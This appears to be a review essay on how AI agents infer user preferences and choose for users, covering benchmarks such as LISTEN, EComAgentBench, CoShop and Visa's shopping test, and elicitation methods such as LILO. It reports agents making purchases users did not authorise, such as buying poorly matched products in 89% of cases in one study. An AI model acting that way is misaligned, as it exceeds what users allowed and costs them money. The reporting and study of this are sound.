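People don't meet these standards either. The clearest evidence comes from the same kind of test, which compares answers across question formats. Collins and James (2015) describe experiments from the early 1970s in which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's responses to the same lotteries often changed with the method of asking. No single set of standard preferences over risk could explain the responses. In *Preference Reversals in Willingness to Pay and Choice*, O'Donnell, Evers and colleagues (2019) found that people consistently leaned more towards enjoyable consumer goods when choosing and more towards useful ones when stating what they would pay.

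The surrounding options affect stated payments less than choices, and *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* proposes that this may be because questions about money lead people to think of market prices. Something similar may happen when an item query asks a model what a traveller would pay for a flight. The model's training text includes many fares, so its answer could partly reflect what such flights usually cost instead of what this traveller would pay.

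On some tests, models have been more consistent than people. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. It averaged above 0.997 in every domain on a measure of consistency where 1 means that one set of preferences can explain all the choices. Human subjects in similar experiments scored lower. But with two goods and few budgets, choices have few chances to contradict each other. The paper also cites a study in which giving models expert personas made them substantially less consistent, which is relevant to LISTEN because its prompts always include a persona.

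Human inconsistency is a good reason not to demand perfection from a model. It doesn't show that a particular model is consistent enough, because none of the experiments with people used the items and questions in Ford and colleagues' audit. They propose running the same audit on both. A fair comparison would also have to deal with several differences:

- Each model answered every query 15 times. People who answer once give a less precise average, so the same inconsistency is harder to detect.
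- The models couldn't see their earlier answers, but people remember theirs and may try to match them. The researchers could space out the questions for people or show the models their earlier answers.
- The test should check each person's answers against that person's own. Pooling people with different tastes could make a group of perfectly consistent people look inconsistent.

The comparison should also measure how much worse each inconsistency makes the choice. A person and a model may both fail the joint test, but if the person's errors only affect near ties and the model's errors lead to a flight that is $100 worse, the traveller has good reason to choose without the model.

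### Consistency and fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the model's judgments match the user's preferences. The audit has no human data to measure it, but inconsistency between the model's answers still puts a lower limit on their error. In the earlier example, the second offer's advantage was $50 in the item queries and $20 in the direct query. If the user's true advantage is D, the errors are |50 − D| and |20 − D|, which add up to at least $30, so at least one answer must be wrong by $15 or more. This assumes that the user's preferences fit a dollar utility. If both answers had been $50, the lower limit would be zero, but the true advantage could still be −$100.

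Making the answers consistent therefore may not make them more accurate. A program could replace the $50 and $20 with their average, $35. This helps if the true value is $35 but doesn't change the average error if it is $100. Retraining can also produce consistent preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched those targets. But someone has to choose the targets, and a traveller who could state an exact exchange rate between money and time would have little need for a model to infer it.

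Researchers can measure a model's consistency separately from its agreement with people. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, examined how reviewers of scientific papers turn ratings of qualities such as soundness into an overall score. They measured how consistently each model combined these ratings across reviews, and how closely its method matched that of human reviewers. GPT-4o did significantly better than Llama 3.1 70B on both measures. The human standard was a pattern estimated from many reviewers, so a model could match it well and still disagree with an individual reviewer.

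For a single traveller, the equivalent test is to put the item and offer-pair queries to the person who wrote the request. Ford and colleagues suggest doing this to find out which type of query, if either, better recovers the values people state.

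## How often the pick matches what the person ranked or asked for

LISTEN's main experiment tests fidelity by checking where each method's pick falls in the decision-maker's own ranking. In the published version, Jovine and colleagues ran LISTEN-U and LISTEN-T 40 times per problem with each of their two models. They compared the two algorithms with four alternatives:

- picking an item at random
- weighting every numerical attribute equally
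- giving the model the whole list in one call
- having four other people read the utterance and choose for themselves

### LISTEN's results

In their preprint, Jovine and colleagues chart the scores without stating the values. They describe in words how the two algorithms compared with random picks and equal weights when using Llama, and report that Gemini's results were similar.

| Problem | LISTEN-U | LISTEN-T |
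|---|---|---|
| Exam schedules | Started near random, finished best of all | Better than both |
| Chicago to New York | Close to random | Better than both |
| Ithaca to Reston | Very good | Better than both |
| Headphones | Very good | Better than both |

The preprint had a fifth problem that the published version leaves out, choosing among 800 itineraries for a student's flight from New York to Chicago. The results for this problem were similar to those for the Chicago flights, so LISTEN-U probably did poorly there too. A new user can't tell in advance whether LISTEN-U will do very well or no better than chance, so on this evidence LISTEN-T is the safer default.

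The exam problem changed the most between the two versions. The preprint's expert list contained 100 tied schedules, while the published list ranks 11. A random pick lands on the longer list 2% of the time and on the shorter one 0.2% of the time. With batches of 32, LISTEN-T would receive an average of 14 of the 100 schedules, but only 1.6 of the 11. LISTEN-U scores every schedule in both versions, but its top pick now has to be one of 11 rather than one of 100. It won in the preprint against this much easier target, so the result may not hold for the published list.

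The comparison with a single call matters most to people with short lists, since one call costs far less than 25. All 77 headphone models fit easily into one prompt. The exam schedules come to 54,318 numbers, and Lin and colleagues found in tests that accuracy falls well before a list gets that long.

The four alternatives don't include an ordinary sort. The exam utterance lists its priorities in order, so a spreadsheet could remove every schedule with more than one direct clash, then sort the rest by quints, then by quads, and so on. If the registrar meant that order literally, the sort would find the best schedule without weights or batches. A language model could still help by turning the utterance into instructions for the spreadsheet.

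### What the score measures

On the larger sets, LISTEN's score is close to pass-or-fail, so the average shows how often the pick was on the expert's list but almost nothing about where it ranked.

The headphone score also depends on rank, so very different methods can get the same average. Listed pairs score from 0.013 for the student's favourite to 0.195 for the fifteenth-ranked pair, and unlisted pairs score 0.604. A method that picks the favourite 68% of the time and an unlisted pair otherwise would average 0.20. So would a method that picks the fifteenth-ranked pair 99% of the time and an unlisted pair otherwise. Which method is better for the student depends on how bad the unlisted pairs are, but all unlisted pairs get the same score.

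The comparisons also rest on very different amounts of evidence. Equal weights always lead to the same item, so that method makes one pick per problem, and its score on the larger sets is either close to zero or about 0.5. LISTEN-T beat it on every problem in the preprint, so the equal-weights picks on the larger sets were almost certainly not on the experts' lists. One miss per problem is little evidence about equal weights in general. The four other readers make four picks per problem. If two of the four are on the list, the 95% confidence interval for such readers' success rate is 7% to 93%.

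In the preprint, Jovine and colleagues also point out that the score ignores how much better one ranked item is than the next, and that experts can make mistakes when they rank. They fitted linear utility functions to the rankings to address both problems, but these functions assume that the expert's preferences are linear. A simpler remedy would be to ask the expert to compare the model's pick with their own favourite in an offer-pair query. A flight worth $5 less to the traveller than their favourite would then count as a near miss, and one worth $150 less as a serious error.

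### One expert and four other readers

Each ranking comes from one person, and Jovine and colleagues acknowledge that it may not generalise. This isn't a flaw in itself, since a preference oracle is supposed to choose for one person. But the four problems cover at most four people, and a method that works for them could fail for others.

The four other readers' first choices were often not on the decision-maker's list, so a model whose pick is not on the list may still have understood the request as well as a person would.

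In the Chicago request, for example, the traveller "strongly" prefers to leave after 3:30 pm on Friday and "highly" prefers a direct flight. Suppose a direct flight leaves at 1 pm and a one-stop flight leaves at 4 pm. Both meet the requirements, but the request doesn't make clear which preference is stronger, so anyone but the traveller has to guess.

The readers may also have missed because choosing from thousands of schedules is tiring and they had nothing at stake. The decision-makers, for their part, might rank the items differently a month later. To test these explanations, researchers could have each decision-maker rank the items twice, and give the readers a short list that mixes the decision-maker's favourites with other items. If the decision-makers ranked consistently and the readers still chose differently, the utterance would be the likely cause.

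### Requirements the shopper doesn't spell out

Several shopping tests from 2026 judge picks against a list of requirements instead of a ranking. In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026) had seven models carry out 662 shopping tasks. Each task starts from a real Amazon product, and a program turns some of its attributes into about ten requirements. On average, six are in the shopper's opening request, two are in a saved profile, and the shopper reveals the other two only if the model asks the right question. The model can search 3.7 million products and has 100 steps to recommend exactly one. A recommendation counts as correct if it is the original product or meets every requirement.

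Some of the requirements in the opening request are only implied. For example, one shopper wants a charger with an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which means micro USB. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of implicit requirements rose:

| Implicit requirements | Tasks | GPT-5.4 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 215 | 59.1% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 335 | 44.5% | 36.1% |
| 3 or more | 112 | 31.2% | 27.2% |

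The total number of requirements had no such effect. The seven models averaged 35% on tasks with 8 or 9 requirements and 43% on tasks with 11 or more. The groups in the table contain different products and kinds of request, so implicit wording may not explain the whole drop. But the drop suggests that users get better picks when they state a requirement explicitly, such as "micro USB".

The models also did worse on requirements outside the opening request. GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements in the request, 70% of those in the profile and 71% of those it could learn only by asking. Almost every model opened the profile, so the main problem was using the information, not finding it.

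An agent can meet a requirement by luck. Claude Opus 4.6 asked the shopper questions in no more than about a fifth of tasks, yet it met 69% of the requirements that it could learn only by asking. Some of these are easy to meet. The shopper looking for a charger, for instance, wants a USB connection and an average rating of at least 3.5 stars, which many chargers have.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, at 57.1%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 47.0%. Newer models have since replaced both. Claude finished only 84.6% of its tasks, while GPT-5.4 finished 99.4%. Among the tasks each model finished, Claude was right 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 47%. More than a third of Claude's failures therefore came from not making a valid recommendation, rather than from making a bad one.

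These figures measure how well an agent can reconstruct a specification in a task with no trade-offs. The requirements come from the product's listing, including its errors, so the shopper looking for the charger asks for an operating system called "2-COIN". Every requirement is compulsory, so an agent that picks a better and cheaper charger in dark grey fails if the profile says black, even though a real shopper might be happy with it. Du and colleagues chose this design because it makes grading reliable. Their program fixes the right answer before a model writes any text, and a model judges only the few cases where the agent recommends a different product. Of the 1,838 correct answers, 95.5% were the original product.

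### Checklists that a model writes and grades

*AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real tastes but relies much more on a model's judgment. The study used Amazon customers who had written at least 100 reviews. From each customer's purchases and reviews, GPT-5-mini wrote a shopper profile and a checklist covering brand, price, reviews, functions, appearance and purchase terms such as delivery. Eight AI systems each received the profile, searched the open web and returned a list of products. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each product met each item on the checklist.

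The table gives the highest score for each type of request, as the share of checklist items that the products met.

| Request | Best system | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery product by exact name | Claude Sonnet 4 Search | 38% |
| Grocery product by its main features | Claude Sonnet 4 Search | 36% |
| Grocery product by brand and type | Claude Sonnet 4 Search | 35% |
| Type of electronics | ChatGPT Search | 30% |
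| Type of home or kitchen product | ChatGPT Search | 29% |
| Type of clothing, shoes or jewellery | ChatGPT Search | 28% |
| No request, only the description | Claude Sonnet 4 Search | 21% |

Part of the shortfall comes from broken or irrelevant links, which affected 25% of the products from ChatGPT Search and 59% of those from Agent-E, the worst system on this measure. When Kim and colleagues excluded these cases, the agents that browse websites themselves overtook the chatbots with a search tool.

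Kim and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini's grading by having people assess 50 of the cases. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.73 between the model and the people and 0.77 between two people. GPT-5-mini is therefore nearly as good as a person at checking a product page against a checklist.

It is harder to show that the checklist describes what the customer wants. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini was given two products that the same customer had rated, one high and one low, and used the checklist to guess which was which. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 54% when it had only the shopping request. But the products and the checklist both came from the customer's own history, so the checklist may partly record those same purchases. The customers never saw the checklists or the recommendations.

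One result suggests that the checklists may be too strict. When the request named an exact product that the customer had bought, Claude Sonnet 4 Search found the right brand and type 86% of the time, but its recommendations met only 38% of the checklist. Kim and colleagues conclude that finding a product is easier than personalising the choice. But customers may also often buy things that fail much of their own checklist, because they prefer low prices and familiar brands without insisting on them. Scoring the customers' past purchases against the same checklists would help to decide between these explanations.

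### Visa's shopping test

Visa (2026) published results on 5 November for 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop. The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that agents based on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse shared first place.

Another AI agent plays the shopper. It has a list of needs, such as a 30-day return period and compatibility with a child's games console, but mentions only some of them unless the model asks. If no product fits, the right answer is not to buy. The model must also learn enough to justify its choice, so a suitable television bought on a lucky guess counts as a failure.

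A week later, Visa's Taiwanese branch gave slightly different figures. 蘇 (2026), in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, reports an average pass rate of 56.6% and adds that 53% of the failed runs ended in a purchase. So out of every 100 runs, about 57 passed, 23 ended with a purchase the model shouldn't have made, and 20 failed without a purchase. Failures that end in a purchase are worse for the user, who may have to return the product. In some of these, though, the model may have bought a suitable product without asking enough questions.

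The test ends when the model decides what to buy, so the headline failure rate covers only product choice and doesn't measure whether agents can complete an order. Visa plans to add checkout and payment later.

Each model attempted each task three times and passed all three in 33% of cases. That figure would be 18% if every attempt had an independent 56.6% chance of success, and 56.6% if models always repeated their first result. The actual figure is in between, so models could pass some tasks reliably, but a single success was weak evidence that a model would succeed again. The five models that uncovered the most needs passed 68% of attempts, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest.

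Visa has a commercial interest in these results because it earns money from card payments and sells tools that let AI agents make them. Evidence that agents can't yet be trusted with shopping helps make the case for those tools. One passage in the write-up mentions Visa's own products as a response to the problem and cites a survey in which only 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and Visa also has reasons not to make agents look hopeless, since it wants them to shop. But Visa chose the tasks and the pass mark, and a more lenient rule on lucky guesses might have raised the pass rate.

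### Buying when the fit is poor

Finding the best item in a set doesn't settle whether to buy it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, October 2026) tested sixteen models on the decision to buy. Each model saw one product, some information about the shopper and an instruction to handle the purchase. In the starting case, the product suited the shopper's taste, the reviews resolved their main concern, the price was normal and returns were possible. The researchers then worsened these conditions one at a time.

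When the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste, the models still went ahead with the purchase in 89% of cases, even though the prompt stated the mismatch in a labelled field. Fifteen people judged the same kind of case, imagining they were the shopper. They would have let the agent buy without asking in 29% of their judgments, wanted it to check first in 47%, and didn't want it to buy in 24%.

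The researchers encouraged the models to buy by telling them in the prompt that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the job unfinished. When they varied the user's instruction, the purchase rate in the starting case rose from 34% with the most cautious wording to 97% with the most permissive. A company can therefore make its agent check with users much more often by rewording the instruction. But Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 models bought products that didn't suit the shopper in 57% to 77% of cases, even though they never bought when the product information left the shopper's main concern unanswered.

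The models followed a price limit far more closely than a description of taste. When the price was 20% above the shopper's stated maximum, they bought in only 0.4% of cases. Below the maximum, price made little difference under the neutral and more permissive instructions, and the models bought almost as often at 90% of the maximum as at 12%.

The human standard is less certain than these contrasts make it seem. The fifteen people were acting out someone else's profile, two had co-written the study, and they often disagreed. Even in the starting case, where everything was favourable, they allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 judgments. Shimizu and colleagues found that some of this disagreement was personal and predictable. Given 30 to 40 of one person's judgments, a simple statistical model could predict with a median accuracy of 79% whether that person would allow an automatic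 purchase.

The researchers also turned each person's judgments into a short list of rules, such as to ask before buying a product that can't be returned, and added the list to the prompt. The models' rate of buying in unauthorised cases fell by an average of 35 percentage points, but the worst model still bought in 48% of them. The rules came from the same cases used in the test, so this result shows how well the models follow rules, not how well the rules would work on new purchases.

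### Many choices for the same person

An agent can make choices that are each acceptable but that, over time, change what a person ends up with. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in two studies in *The Basic B**** Effect*. They measured distinctiveness, which is higher when a person's choices are less popular with other people, and diversity, which is how much those choices differ from each other.

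The first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 people followed. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a person already followed, so no single choice could be badly wrong. A general agent had no information about the person, while a personalised agent had their age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The baseline was a random choice from each pair.

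In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from sets of 150. Agents based on GPT-5-mini picked the same number of items from the same sets, and the personalised ones used a summary of the person's ChatGPT history. For each study, the table shows in standard deviations how the agents' choices differed from the comparison.

| Measure | Facebook, general | Facebook, personalised | Films, books and podcasts, general | Films, books and podcasts, personalised |
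|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Diversity of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Psychological diversity in the Facebook study is the variety of personalities among the pages' followers. In the second study, it is the average difference between numerical representations of the items.

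The general agent's large drop in distinctiveness is unsurprising, because an agent that knows nothing about a person has little basis for recommending anything but the usual favourites. In the second study, personalised agents picked less popular items than the people themselves did, which doesn't fit the idea that AI makes everyone's choices more alike. This is also a mismatch, because someone who wants to watch well-known films isn't well served by obscure ones. However, the study didn't ask people whether they liked the agents' choices, so a difference from their own picks isn't necessarily a worse result for them.

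Matz and colleagues also found that people with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than anyone else to get unusual recommendations from their agents. The exception was agents that saw which films, books or podcasts the person had picked and then chose new ones of the same kind, especially when they chose the whole set at once. But agents that used these past choices made less distinctive and less diverse selections overall than agents that used the ChatGPT summary.

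## When the written preferences are not what the person wants

A pick can disappoint a user because the model misread the request or because the user's request didn't accurately describe what they wanted. In the shopping test by Du and colleagues, models did worse when shoppers expressed their requirements indirectly, so a model that understood the requests better could have made better picks. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which the agent understands the request. A traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but never mentioned.

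LISTEN's score only compares the pick with the expert's ranking, so it can't separate these causes. One way to separate them is to keep the same model and change how it learns about the person.

### Instructions compared with choices

Ellis and Huang had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries, such as a sure prize and an 80% chance of a larger one. After 13 choices, each person wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices while they did. Their bonus could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write good instructions. They then made 13 new choices themselves.

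The agents used Claude Opus 4.5. The match rate is the share of a person's new choices that an agent predicted correctly.

| What the agent knew about the person | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two earlier choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

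The agent did better with earlier choices than with written instructions. The difference was statistically clear but small, at less than half a question out of 13. With no information, the agent was right 65% of the time. Instructions raised that by 6 percentage points, and choices raised it by 9. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy the agent reached with written instructions, provided they came from the harder types of question.

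An agent that read the instructions Claude wrote did about as well as one that saw the choices. This means the model could follow good instructions, and most of the shortfall came from what people had written. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's 1,546, but length alone may not explain the difference. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, instructions written by GPT-5.4 led to a match rate of 71%, while Claude's led to 74%.

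Choices were the better source for 46% of people, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The gap was widest for people whose choices violated the standard theory of choice under risk. Such a person might take a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both chances by four, so under the theory the preference shouldn't change. Each such reversal was associated with a drop in the match rate of 4.1 points from instructions and 2.6 points from choices. People with no reversals communicated about equally well either way.

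Ellis and Huang also tested agents that had both the instructions and the choices. For Claude, the two sources led to different predictions on 25% of questions, and the agent with both followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts. Given the overall match rates, the choices must have been right in about 14 of every 25 conflicts and the instructions in about 11, so Claude mostly followed the slightly less accurate source. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions in 49% of its conflicts. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain this difference, but they didn't test that.

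Asking users whether an agent should use their choices or their instructions may not help. Excluding ties, 56% of the people asked picked the better source, which is not significantly different from chance. Most people picked the source they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

A lottery is much simpler than a flight. It consists of prizes and probabilities, and a standard formula for attitudes to risk predicted 75% of the new choices. LISTEN's exam schedules have thirteen attributes, and two choices could not reveal the weights on all of them. A written request can also state a hard constraint in a few words, whereas a traveller's past bookings might never show a $400 limit. But having more attributes also makes preferences harder to describe, so the experiment doesn't settle whether written requests or past choices would work better for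 flights. It does show that people's instructions can leave out useful information even in a simple setting.

### Abstract priorities and concrete features

People also have trouble saying what they value in AI models' answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about seven qualities of AI answers, such as being factual or creative. They then held several conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participants rated every answer from 1 to 100.

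Length, which the survey had not mentioned, was the feature most strongly associated with the ratings. Among answers to the same message, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the other measured features and the model that wrote it. Stated priorities explained the ratings much less well. Chen and colleagues designed a text measure for each of the seven qualities. For example, they measured being factual and informative by the density of numbers and names. On average, the ratings of people who gave a quality higher priority did not clearly depend more on its text measure.

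The text measures may partly explain this, since several had little to do with the qualities people perceived. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how other participants perceived each model. People who prioritised a quality did give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. The priorities were therefore informative, but a program could not easily connect them to features of the text.

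Concrete requests were more informative. Some participants asked in written feedback for shorter or longer answers, and these requests correlated with how much length affected their ratings in other conversations. The estimated effect of length would be about 6 points lower for someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation than for someone who never mentioned length. This difference is roughly enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers.

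Information about the person barely improved predictions of which answer they would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model that still treated everyone alike improved it by 1.11. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is too few to estimate individual weights well. The survey also revealed little about which qualities people would give up for others, because they rated being factual, helpful and well written as almost equally important, with averages between 87 and 90 out of 100.

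### Preferences that form while looking

A request can also be incomplete because the user has no preference yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a beginner buying hiking boots, who may not know that the depth of the lugs on the sole affects which terrain is safe. Asking this person what lug depth they want is no use. Drawing on consumer research, Saracay and colleagues argue that people construct many of their preferences as they look at options and learn about them. They divide features by what a person needs before forming a preference:

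- For search features, such as price or size, a question is enough.
- For experience features, such as whether a film builds tension slowly, people need to see examples.
- For credence features, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, they need an explanation.

In a small test, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and considered ten features. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once, though the features they asked about varied from person to person. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Any written preference counted, so the test doesn't show whether these preferences would last or lead to a sweater the person liked better.

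Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated shopper choose from a catalogue of clothes, films or books. Each task has four stages:

1. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns. It can retrieve 50 items from the catalogue and show the shopper ten.
2. The agent searches more thoroughly, with up to 250 retrievals.
3. It writes a report recommending five items.
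4. The shopper picks one, judging the items only on features about which they have formed a preference.

The right answer is an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The table shows how often the shopper chose it.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
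| GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% accuracy when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start and 27.6% in the full task, so weak search skills don't explain the low scores. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples or explanations for some features. Newer models have since replaced these models.

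The agents did little to help shoppers learn. They asked questions and showed items but didn't volunteer explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm something the shopper had already said clearly. When agents showed an item, they often described only the features the shopper had mentioned. Replacing these descriptions with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy from 36% to 46%.

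Shoppers who had learned too little also made worse final choices. For clothes, GPT-5.2's five recommendations included the right item 65% of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56% of the time. Incomplete or misleading reports caused some of these mistakes across the models.

CoShop simplifies how people form preferences. The right item is fixed from the start, so the shopper forms a preference by learning one of that item's features, and its preferences never change. A typical film has about 88 of these features, far more than most people consider when choosing a film. The shopper is a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, and can use a complete description that a person might only skim. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that agents fail to explain things than it is that real shoppers would gain 10 percentage points from longer descriptions.

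### Adding past choices to the prompt

The easiest remedy for a user is to let the software add their earlier choices to the prompt, which takes almost no effort if it already has the records. In the lottery experiment, adding 13 choices improved results by 3 percentage points over written instructions.

The benefit is less certain for products. In the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues, models exaggerated a guest's taste for costly features after seeing just three expensive bookings. In CoShop, both models tested were less accurate in all three catalogues when given the shopper's history. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy with films fell from 46% to 24%.

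Some models may not be good at inferring preferences from choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that without specific training, models often make simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. The underlying study, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025), concludes that models can learn this kind of reasoning from examples and apply it in new domains. With lotteries, though, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted choices about as well as the standard formula did.

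### Asking the user to compare options

Software can also choose its questions to learn as much as possible from each answer. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) reports that results were often more accurate when a model asked users questions than when users wrote their own prompts, and that answering took comparable or less mental effort. Another advantage of comparisons is that a statistical model can process the answers.

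Suppose an hour is worth $20, $35 or $50 to a traveller, and the program starts by treating these values as equally likely. These starting beliefs are called the prior. The program asks the traveller to choose between flight A ($200, 6 hours) and flight C ($300, 3 hours). If an hour is worth v dollars, C is better by 3v − 100, which is −$40, $5 or $50. People's answers vary, so the program uses the logit model for the chance that the traveller picks C:

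P(C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(3v − 100)/20))

The 20 in the formula sets how noisy the answers are. The formula gives 12%, 56% and 92% for $20, $35 and $50 an hour. If the traveller picks C, the program multiplies each starting probability by the matching percentage and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This gives 7%, 35% and 58%, so $20 is unlikely. To separate $35 from $50, the program could next offer flight A against a three-hour flight at $330, which is the better choice at $50 an hour but not at $35.

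One way to choose questions is by expected information gain:

EIG(q) = H(now) − expected H(after the answer to q)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first question above has an expected gain of 0.36 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the value with certainty.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combines this method with an LLM. The LLM lists ten features that might matter and ranks them, and the ranking sets the prior. A program picks the most informative comparison, the LLM puts it into words, and the program updates the weights after each answer. About 40 people per method answered questions for five minutes and then chose one news article from each of 15 pairs. Given the same answers, the statistical model predicted their choices better than a prompted LLM did.

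Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, adapted the approach to choosing a home. An LLM interviews the renter, then returns a ranking of the features and limits such as a maximum rent. For a feature with rank r and variance s², the program draws a weight from a normal distribution with this mean and spread:

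w ~ N(0, s² / (largest s² × r))

It uses the drawn weights to answer five imaginary comparisons, which give the statistical model a starting point. It then asks the renter to make 25 real comparisons. Eichelbeck and colleagues tested three starting points on homes in Madrid, each described by 12 features.

| Starting point | Pairs of homes ordered correctly at the end |
|---|---|
| Weights that the LLM states directly | 48.8% |
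| Fixed weights that the researchers chose | 60.5% |
| Weights drawn from the LLM's ranking | 61.3% |

Guessing would get 50%, so with directly stated weights the system learned nothing useful even after 25 answers. LISTEN-U's first weights could have the same problem. The LLM's ranking worked much better but had no clear advantage over the fixed weights. Eichelbeck and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights happened to suit most of their simulated renters, who came from only four profiles.

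The formula may limit how much the ranking helps. It centres every weight on zero, so the ranking affects how large a weight is likely to be but not whether it is positive or negative, and the program can start out giving higher rents better scores. It also uses each feature's variance before rescaling, so stating the rent in thousands of euros instead of euros would shrink its likely weight.

The renters in this test were language models, so it doesn't measure how much work 25 comparisons would be for a person. *ProCompNav* (2026) offers a rough guide from a different task, in which an agent asks questions to find the object a user means. People took a median of 2.69 seconds to answer a question with two possible answers and 9.25 seconds to answer an open-ended one, and all 20 participants preferred the two-answer format. At that speed, 25 answers would take just over a minute, though comparing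 two homes on 12 features would surely take longer than answering one of those questions.

### Feedback in the user's own words

A user can describe preferences over the whole set in one sentence, whereas a comparison covers only two items. The program can rank hundreds of pairs of flights from "Anything under four hours is fine, so after that just save me money." No fixed pair of weights on flight time and price can express this preference.

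Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, use such sentences in Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good options when each one is expensive to test. LILO works as follows:

1. An LLM asks the user some general questions about their goals.
2. The program tests a batch of options and shows the user the results.
3. The LLM asks questions about these results, and the user answers in ordinary language.
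4. Using all the answers so far, the LLM judges which option in each of up to 64 pairs the user would prefer.
5. A statistical model called a Gaussian process turns these judgments into an estimated utility for every option, with a measure of its uncertainty.
6. The program picks the next batch, favouring options that may be better than the best so far, and returns to step 2.

The LLM translates the user's words into comparisons, and the statistical model allows for some of those comparisons being wrong. The LLM never chooses the final option or sets any weights. Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried having the LLM score each option, which worked less well.

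LILO was tested on ten problems with Llama 3.3 70B. One set of problems resembles picking from a long list, with 15,625 neural network designs that differ in accuracy, size and speed. LILO generally found better options than methods that used comparisons or exact utility scores, especially in the early rounds. With one message per round, it could do as well as methods that received 8 to 16 comparisons or scores per round. The other methods caught up in later rounds.

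The main tests ran for eight rounds with two questions each, plus two at the start, so a user would write about 18 answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues caution that it is hard to compare the effort of writing a message with the effort of judging pairs. One open-ended answer takes as long as three or four two-answer questions, according to the timings in *ProCompNav*, so a message that replaces eight comparisons would still save time.

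LILO shows how much a program can learn from a good description of what the user wants, but real users may write less useful messages. Its simulated user was an LLM that had a description of the true utility function, so it could state its preferences exactly, which the people in Ellis and Huang's experiment often couldn't do. In *ProCompNav*, 89.1% of the open-ended answers that participants gave in Korean were three words or fewer, much shorter than those of simulated users.

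### Letting the user edit what the model inferred

A user who answers 25 comparisons usually can't see what the program has concluded from them. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) criticizes methods that learn from comparisons because users can't easily inspect or adjust the result. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested a way to put the conclusions into words in *From Weights to Words*.

Their system first shows an LLM many pairs of options and has it give reasons for choosing each one, then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions. For films, these include emotional depth, action and humour. The LLM compares films on each dimension, and a program uses the results to place every film on a scale. When a person picks one film over another, the system can then infer, for example, that they love emotional depth and aren't interested in action.

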